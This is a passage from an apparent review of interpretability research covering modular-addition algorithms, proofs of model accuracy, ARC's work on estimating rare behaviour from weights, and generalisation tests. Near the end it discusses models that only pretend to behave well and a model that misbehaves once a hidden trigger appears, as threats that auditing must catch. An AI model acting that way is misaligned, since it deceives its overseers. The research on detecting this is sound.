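### Other algorithms with the same accuracy

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock algorithm and found that other networks add well without it. They used 59 in place of 113. One of their networks, which was much like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, learned the Clock algorithm. In another, they fixed the attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input counts, so that both numbers always counted equally. That network learned a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

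The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. With five numbers, the point halfway between 3 and 4 is at 252°, the one halfway between 0 and 2 is at 72°, and the one for 1 + 1 is at the position of 1, also 72°. All three pairs sum to 2 modulo 5, and their points lie on one line through the centre because 252° and 72° are half a turn apart. The points for pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so the network can work out the answer from the line. The Clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on different inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, and two simple units can compute an absolute value, as they do in the six-weight toy network.

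Zhong and colleagues used a weakness of the Pizza algorithm to test for it. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the point halfway between them is close to the centre, where it is hard to tell which line the point is on. In the example, the point for 3 + 4 is 0.81 from the centre, but the point for 0 + 2 is only 0.31 away. Using several circles usually compensates for this, so Zhong and colleagues removed all but one. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention then fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. On a single circle, the Pizza formula also accounts for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

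Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and normal. Among those that used clean circles, the method changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before the change. But only 34% of the one-layer networks used clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper left it to later work to explain how those networks add. The threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the others may be close variants. Even so, the famous explanation fits only a minority of the networks trained on this one sum.

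*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), published two years later, makes the opposite claim in its title, that networks share one algorithm. Both claims could be right, because two networks can follow the same broad plan but carry out the steps differently. Predicting which inputs a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing those steps, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms fail on different pairs of inputs.

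An algorithm can also stay hidden because researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use nearly all the possible circles, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mess comes from putting the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. If each number is placed according to its exponent, multiplying two numbers means adding their positions. For example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵, or 32. Divided by 5, that leaves a remainder of 2, as does the ordinary product, 12. With the numbers in this order, the network uses only a few circles and turns multiplication into addition. A different description could also reveal an algorithm in the tangled grids that Wolfram couldn't explain.

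### Three explanations of the same networks

Researchers have disagreed more openly about networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying one after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses a version of the task in which a network trains on a random 40% of the entries in a 120-by-120 table of these combinations. The other 8,640 entries test whether it has learned the rule.

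*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an explanation that includes the Clock algorithm as a special case. Mathematicians can write each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out one permutation after the other. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies them and compares the product with every possible answer. In its simplest form, the comparison undoes a proposed answer and counts how many of the five objects are back where they started. The right answer puts all five back, and a wrong one puts back at most three.

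Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and claimed to have completely reverse-engineered a different algorithm. They found that each hidden unit responds to one small fact about the result, such as whether it moves object 2 to place 4. If the permutation that acts first moves object 2 to place 5, and the next moves whatever is in place 5 to place 4, then the result moves object 2 to place 4, and the unit can ignore everything else about the two permutations. When the facts match like this, the unit's two inputs cancel out. When they don't, the unit can switch on and raise the scores of all the answers that move object 2 somewhere else. With enough units, only one answer has the top score. The set of all permutations that share such a fact is an example of a coset.

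Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had found a real property of the units, which have both the matrix property and the coset property. But neither team had explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the multiplication step as a black box, and the coset account fits many sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

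Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron can swap its corners. For five objects there are usually five such points, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network has at least one unit for every ordered pair of them, 25 in all. This explained why, in the earlier results, networks learned one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. The rarer family needs at least ten points, and so 100 units instead of 25.

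Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account by intervening on the network and watching its performance. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the account can't fit, and the results still favoured the account. The interventions could have shown that the account was wrong, but passing them was only weak evidence that it was right. Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test that one of them, Jason Gross, had recently developed with other researchers.

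### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a proof that it gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Running a small network on every input also proves this, but that proof is very long. A good explanation should allow a shorter one, because one step can cover many inputs. They calculate how far the real weights depart from the explanation, and count an input as correct only if the departure is too small to change the answer. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation makes the guaranteed share low.

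Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Each has one layer, one attention head and, calculated from its dimensions, 8,320 weights. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if an input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets roughly 77% of the attention.

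The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern, with averages over all the networks:

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs the network on every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| The network's separate paths | 95.3% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
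| The paths, and how attention depends on size | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The second proof takes less computation because attention takes a weighted average. For example, if the network gives the right answer whenever the input combines 50 and 12 with only 7s or only 20s, it must also be right on the input 7, 20, 50, 12. The proof can therefore skip inputs with four different numbers. The third proof takes even less computation because it groups many small numbers together and assumes the worst case for them. As a result, it fails to cover some inputs that the network gets right.

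The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much information must still be taken from the network for each proof. The brute-force proof treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each input, or about a billion numbers. The third proof leaves about 8,000, roughly the number of weights in the network. So although the task and the algorithm are both easy to state, the explanation accounts for how the network is organised but leaves a lot of detail to be looked up in the network itself.

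The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees largely because of small irregularities in the weights. If 100 errors are each plus or minus 1 at random, their total will usually be within about 10 of zero, but a proof that uses no information about the individual errors has to allow for 100. In a network, the errors from one matrix also pass through the next, so the worst case can grow very quickly. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, estimating typical behaviour from the weights may be more practical than proving a guarantee.

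Better explanations led to better guarantees. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on how large a number is. This assumption is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the networks it fits better tended to have higher guarantees without longer proofs.

Wu and colleagues used the same kind of proof to compare explanations of the permutation networks. They trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects, and all of them got essentially every pair right. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0% for every network. A proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. If a network fitted their account exactly, its symmetry would allow all 14,400 pairs to be checked with one forward pass. The rest of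 the proof measures how far the real network departs from an exact fit.

However, Wu and colleagues' own account also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. When they looked into the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks didn't match the account. Some lacked units for certain pairs of points. The researchers couldn't have learned this from the networks' answers, which were right either way. All of the networks also had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so checking for those properties wouldn't have revealed the mismatch either.

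A high guarantee supports an explanation more strongly than a guarantee of 0% counts against it, because a 0% guarantee may result from a poor translation of the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues admit that their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

### How far the method has reached

These proofs matter more for grading explanations than for saving time, since a second and a half isn't worth the trouble on a network that anyone can test completely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for grading because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple, and they work however the researchers arrived at the explanation. The proofs would also save far more time on larger networks, where trying every input is impossible.

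So far the networks have been tiny. Besides the 151 that pick the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues checked 604 that do the same with inputs of other lengths, and all of them have one layer. The largest language model in He and colleagues' audits of attention heads has about 900,000 times as many weights as these networks. The permutation networks have one hidden layer. Wu and colleagues also report that in 2024 Chun Hei Yip and others bounded the error of modular-addition networks, using an explanation of how the units approximate the cosines.

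Researchers have also had to write the proofs by hand so far, which takes a lot of effort. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the same ideas to crosscoders, which do the job of sparse autoencoders across several layers at once. It identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. Automating that step wouldn't stop errors from adding up from layer to layer, a problem that gets worse as networks get deeper.

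Other researchers have proved narrower guarantees. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which parts of the input receive the most. They then prove that the observation holds for every small change to that input within a set limit. Each guarantee applies only near that one input, and it concerns where the attention goes, which doesn't by itself establish that the model's answer is right.

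## Estimating behaviour from weights compared with estimating it from samples

Unlike a proof about a network, which has to allow for the worst case, an estimate only has to be close. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, wants to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often the network does something, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC is mainly concerned with disasters too rare to show up in a random sample of prompts.

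### Two conclusions from the same hundred runs

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the difference between the two estimates with a function whose input is a string of n bits. Suppose someone roughly estimates from the function's structure that its average output is 0, then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, on the assumption that the untried inputs resemble the tried ones. A mechanistic estimate counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 if n is 20.

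If the function does return 1 every time, the mechanistic estimate is very inaccurate. ARC believes that such a function must have a short structural explanation for its behaviour, and that the estimate should move to 1 only when somebody supplies that explanation.

Refusing to generalise works better in an example from the ARC researcher Mike Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it scores −1. Among the numbers from 1 to 8, three score +1 and five score −1, so treating them as typical gives an estimate of −0.25. The mechanistic estimate starts from 0 and treats each number's score as unrelated to the others. The eight scores add up to −2, which moves the estimate by only 2/2³⁰, or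 about two billionths. Mathematicians have proved that the average approaches 0 as the limit rises. A large random sample would also have given an estimate close to 0, so the example shows only that the mechanistic estimate can be better when there is little data.

Both methods run the function, and Beisbart and Norton would call each run a deduction. The methods differ in the conclusions drawn about untried inputs. Winer even allows the inputs examined in mechanistic estimation to be chosen at random, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on assuming that the rest are similar.

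Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. ARC imagines a program that checks a model's outputs for catastrophes and raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the checker shows that the three are independent. The probability of an alarm is therefore (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a single case by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs, but ARC estimates that about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. That is a little optimistic, because a million random inputs will contain no example of a one-in-a-million condition 37% of the time. But even 100 million samples for each condition would be about three billion times fewer in total than 10¹⁸.

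The result depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of an alarm would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent, and the three separate estimates would be the same.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that for every type of network and every setting of its weights, some explanation not much longer than the list of weights lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

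In symbols, let M_θ(x) be the output of a network with weights θ on a random input x, and let π be the explanation. Let G be the estimator and ε the tolerance, which sets how accurate the estimate has to be. Someone who averages 1/ε² random outputs will have an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. ARC's first version of the principle therefore requires that

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)]

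where E is the average over all inputs. The estimator may take as long as 1/ε² forward passes, give or take a constant factor. If ε is 0.01, that is 10,000 forward passes.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, c, which it calls the context. For a language model, c might be the topic of a question and x its wording. The estimator has to work for a randomly chosen context:

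E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

If the context c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages to estimate. No explanation of the permitted length could list them all, so it has to contain information about how the network works. The inequality applies to the average over contexts because some contexts could be arbitrarily difficult, and the explanation can't be tailored to each one.

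The principle also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Dropping the requirement would make the principle trivial, since sampling already satisfies the rest. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either for the whole network or for any part of it. He warns that his post won't give readers a complete sense of the concept. Without a formal definition, nobody can yet prove or refute the principle in general, although anyone can compare a particular estimator with sampling.

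ARC believes that estimates from weights can match sampling because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. Take a circuit that computes "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", where each of the three bits is 1 half the time. Each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time, so if the brackets were independent, the circuit would output 1 one time in 16. The real figure is one in eight because both brackets use x₂, and an explanation could include this fact. Other surprises are accidents. A circuit with 100 input bits might use only ten of them and happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then show only that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator has to run the 1,024 cases. Because of accidents like this, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes to do much better on trained networks, which it expects to have a lot of structure.

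ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation could be as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable, and another program would use it to calculate the estimate. In effect, ARC is trying to estimate the network's behaviour from its weights without a stated algorithm.

An explanation that nobody can find would be useless, so ARC also proposes a stronger version of the principle, in which a second program builds the explanation while the network trains and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, building the explanation would double the total computing time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

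### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation. It works out how each layer of a network changes a summary of all the inputs at once, instead of putting individual inputs through the network. The summary is made up of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances, which measure how widely a quantity is spread, and covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), so they measure departures from it.

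Consider one ReLU unit with weights 3 and 4 and two independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution (an average of 0 and a variance of 1). The weighted sum is also normal. Its average is 0 and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The ReLU then turns the negative half of the bell curve into zeros, and a short integral gives the average output:

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

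This answer didn't require running the unit on any input. An average over 100 random inputs would have a standard error of about 0.29, and reducing that to 0.01 would take about 85,000 inputs.

The second layer is harder. Suppose another unit in the first layer has weights 4 and −3. Its output has the same average and variance (about 8.5) as the first unit's output, and the two are independent because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. A ReLU unit in the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference has an average of 0 and a variance of about 17. If it were normal, the average after the ReLU would be about 1.65, by the earlier formula. The correct figure is 5/(2√π), or about 1.41. The normal approximation fails because both first-layer units output zero at once a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero. A normal variable has zero probability of being exactly zero.

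Tracking higher-order cumulants reduces this error, because they measure some of the departure from a normal distribution. The error is also smaller in wider networks, because a sum of many small, mostly unrelated contributions is close to normally distributed, whatever the distributions of the individual contributions.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks cumulants through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates exactly how each multiplication by weights changes them. It approximates the effect of each ReLU by replacing the function with the polynomial that fits it best where the unit's values are most likely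 to fall. It repeats these two steps until it reaches the output, where the first-order cumulants, or means, are the estimates.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. A layer of 256 units has 256 averages, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and about 183 million fourth-order ones, so greater accuracy quickly requires much more computation. Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store the highest-order cumulants, which accounts for most of their method's advantage over sampling.

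Wu and colleagues also had to take special care with cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. The covariance between two different units tends to shrink as the network gets wider, but a unit's own variance doesn't, so a rough approximation of these cumulants causes much more error. When they left out this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

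### Results for networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues studied untrained networks with all weights drawn at random, and estimated each network's average output over random normal inputs. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of about ε². They prove that their best method reaches the same error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

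The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit and ignores constant factors, so it doesn't predict that a network of width 256 will give a 256-fold saving. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, applies only when the required precision is fairly high, and concerns the average over random networks. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so it excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues think they could extend it.

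In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of between one and ten.

The method gets less accurate as networks get deeper, but sampling doesn't. With two hidden layers, the method's best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows roughly in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If K is 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply the squared error by eight, and doubling the width would cancel this out.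 In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling. The method's code spends most of its running time on a small, unoptimised part of the arithmetic, and it repeats some calculations that the published counts leave out. Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix most of this, which seems plausible but has not been shown.

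Wu and colleagues checked the estimates against the true averages, which they got by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. The theorem supports the method for very wide networks, but the evidence that it works at a width of 256 comes from sampling.

### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues also changed the last step of the network to output 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the value exceeds 3, which was very small in some of the 205 random networks.

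Cumulant propagation was compared with sampling on 5,695 inputs, which took a similar amount of arithmetic. If the true probability of a behaviour is one in a million, about one in 176 samples of that size will contain a case. That sample will give an estimate of 1 in 5,695, which is 176 times too high, and the others will give an estimate of zero. Always guessing zero, without looking at the network, would give a smaller average squared error. By the rule of three, a tester who saw no cases in 5,695 runs could conclude only that the probability was probably below about 1 in 1,900.

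The mechanistic estimates that used third-order cumulants had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000. They were more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly 1 in 57 million. At the lowest probabilities, no method did much better than estimating zero.

The next best method used samples to estimate the cumulants of the value just before the cutoff, then calculated the probability of exceeding 3 from those cumulants. A sample with no rare cases can therefore still help estimate how rare they are, if someone knows how the last step works.

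An earlier ARC study, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, was less encouraging. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often random prompts would make small language models, with one to four layers, produce a particular rare fragment of text. For each prompt, the output was the single fragment with the highest probability under the model. Methods that used the models' internals beat ordinary sampling, according to Hilton's October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. But the method closest to ARC's ideas, which fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it, did worse than importance sampling.

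Importance sampling means choosing inputs that make a rare event more likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads 1 time in 1,024, so 100 attempts will usually produce no cases. With a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time, about 35 of the 100 attempts will succeed. Ten heads are about 357 times as likely with the biased coin, so the correction is to divide 35% by 357, which gives about 1 in 1,020. For a language model, the equivalent of the biased coin is a way of generating prompts that favours the rare fragment, and Wu and Hilton used the model's internals to find one. The winning method therefore generalised from observed outputs, but choosing which outputs to observe required knowledge of the weights.

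David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, calls Wu and Hilton's paper a negative result for ARC's methods in his post *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). The later success of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues doesn't reverse that result, because they used a different kind of network, with random weights, and didn't include importance sampling in their comparison.

### The missing step to trained networks

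Cumulant propagation suits random networks because their activations stay close to a bell curve, and the lowest-order cumulants capture most of the deviation from it. Training can change this. Suppose three units each output +1 or −1 equally often, and the third always equals the product of the first two. Any two are independent, so their averages and covariances are the same as those of three unrelated units, and the connection appears only in a third-order cumulant. Someone who knew only the averages and covariances would expect all three to be +1 one time in eight, but it happens one time in four, because the third unit is +1 whenever the first two are.

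Strong connections like this are unlikely in a wide random network, but training could produce one if it made the network more accurate. A layer of 1,000 units contains about 166 million groups of three, and a connection might involve many more than three units. The estimator would therefore need a way to identify which cumulants to track.

ARC suspects that some form of "advice" could point these out. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the first case because every network starts with random weights. The next step would be a rule for updating the advice each time training adjusts the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder than the first case. By 2025, it had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which training changes only the second.

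Winer gives another reason to follow a network's training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like that, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, much as it is with the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and her colleagues. Someone who had watched the structure form might still be able to describe it. ARC's plan therefore relies on the training history as well as the finished program, and in the worst case that history would be essential.

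The training recipe could also help express the explanation. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning method, together with the random numbers used in training, determines all its weights, but producing them takes a whole training run. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. He describes many of these ideas as half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind. He writes that continued failure to find simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

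Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a very small network, with hidden layers of eight units, to imitate a random network with hidden layers of 16. They adjusted the small network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as the network learns.

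### Facts that come from outside the network

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that the approach could handle models trained on real data even if the mathematics worked. GPT-2 tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together in the training data. Nothing inside the network explains the pattern, so ARC would have to accept some facts like this as given. But if it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, the explanation couldn't help detect a model that only pretends to behave well. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could decide which facts to accept.

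He also worried about wasted effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning about gravity. A search for the best explanation could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the parts that matter for safety.

In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi that ARC's position had changed. ARC now thinks that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. Only facts about where the inputs come from have to be taken as given, and ARC would prefer the simplest set of such facts. The assumption that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the assumption that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. According to the reply, ARC also no longer needs to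 decide in advance what deserves explaining, because the estimator can work out unimportant details when a question requires them. These claims are clearer than ARC's earlier ones and easier to disprove, but they are still mostly predictions.

Estimating behaviour from weights also requires knowing how often people send different inputs. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property turns up twice. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue. If the three properties always occurred together, the rate would be two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The weights don't determine which figure is right, although the model may have learned some of this pattern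 from its training data.

Winer accepts that people have to learn such things by observation. He thinks this is safe because nothing has shaped the world's inputs to fool people, as training might have shaped a model's weights. In his simplest case, each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown average. Suppose the variance is 1, the true average is 0 and a behaviour occurs whenever the input exceeds 3, which happens about once in 741 inputs. A sample of 100 inputs will contain no cases of the behaviour 87% of the time. But anyone who knows the cutoff can use the same 100 inputs to estimate the average to within about 0.1, and then calculate the behaviour's rate with a typical error of about a third. The calculation depends on the assumption that inputs still follow the normal distribution beyond 3, where most samples of 100 contain no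 data. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that it may be impossible to estimate a large language model's rare behaviour well. He asks how anyone could calculate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A vast number of stories could lead to that ending. According to Matolcsi, ARC's usual answer was that an estimate needs to be only as good as what the model "knows", but after a year there he still couldn't explain what that meant.

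A correct estimate of how often a model misbehaves may also fail to give any warning. Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano, who led ARC's theoretical work, of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Until somebody does, almost any distribution of test inputs will give those factors an astronomically small probability, so an accurate estimate will be practically zero, even though somebody may one day be able to type them in. Matolcsi says that ARC recognises the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method, but he knew of no proposal for one.

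## Experiments on whether an internal explanation predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network on inputs like the ones they used to find it. This works for a small modular-addition network, because a computer can check every possible input. Most networks have too many possible inputs for that, and the failures people worry about tend to come from inputs that no tester thought of. Several research groups have therefore built explanations from familiar inputs and checked whether they hold on unfamiliar ones. The explanations have often predicted behaviour better than chance, but the parts of the network they describe don't always keep the same role on the unfamiliar inputs.

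### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of up to 40 round brackets. Either of two rules gave the right answer for every training string. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule.

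| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | familiar |
| `()))` | no | no | familiar |
| `())(` | yes | no | unfamiliar |

The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, but it breaks the nesting rule at the third bracket, when one bracket has opened and two have closed.

The networks had one to three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues also varied the number of attention heads, the weight decay (a training setting that favours small weights), the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but their answers to the unfamiliar ones differed widely. Sixty-six networks accepted all 1,000, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, but only three of those rejected every one, as the nesting rule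 requires. Changing only the starting weights or the data order could change the share rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

A third group of 18 networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket, accepting those that began with an opening one. They can't have judged familiar strings this way, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that satisfy neither rule. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training had survived, and that the rest of the network overrode it only on familiar strings. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay. Many of the other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-bracket phase during training. A researcher could have correctly described how one of these 18 networks handled familiar strings and still have wrongly predicted how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

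### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues tried to predict each network's rule from its attention heads on familiar strings. They looked at how much each head attended to each position when the network reached the end of the string and had to answer. A position counts as a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Some heads clearly separated violations from other positions, and Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

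Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the non-violating positions. In `()))`, the last two positions are violations, so both types attend more to them. In `)(((`, only the first position is a violation, so a violation-detecting head attends more to it, while a sign-matching head attends more to the other three.

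The nesting rule, unlike the counting rule, depends on where the violations are, so Li and colleagues guessed that networks with hierarchical heads would follow the nesting rule. The guess was a good one for the 180 networks with two or three layers, since 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

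Li and colleagues also compared how well the heads and the training settings predicted whether a network would follow the nesting rule. They used 150 networks to set up the predictions and 120 others to test them. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen network that follows the rule than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The hierarchical heads scored 0.85, but the training settings alone scored 0.95. Someone who knew how earlier networks with the same settings had turned out would therefore have made better predictions from the settings than from the heads.

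The settings lost this advantage when the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that nobody had tried before. Predictions from the settings then scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, while predictions from the heads still scored 0.73. So the settings were useful mainly as a label for networks whose behaviour people had already observed, and the heads were more useful without such observations.

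### Predictors that aren't causes

Each unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head should therefore attend to the positions that aren't violations, but 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the violations instead.

To find out what the heads contribute, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of violations. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, which suggests that those heads help a network apply the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. The presence of sign-matching heads is therefore good evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, even though these heads make it follow the rule less closely.

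Li and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes them more common. These heads direct attention away from the positions that break the rule, which may also matter.

Li and colleagues got this result only when they classified the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the forecasts, ablating either type tended to reduce the number of rejections. Familiar strings alone could have been used to forecast the rule, but not to identify the heads that counteracted it.

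Ablation's effect on familiar strings also did little to predict its effect on unfamiliar ones. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the two effects were only weakly correlated across the networks (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that the networks have backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but not on others. If they are right, researchers who disable a component and see no change can't conclude that it is unimportant.

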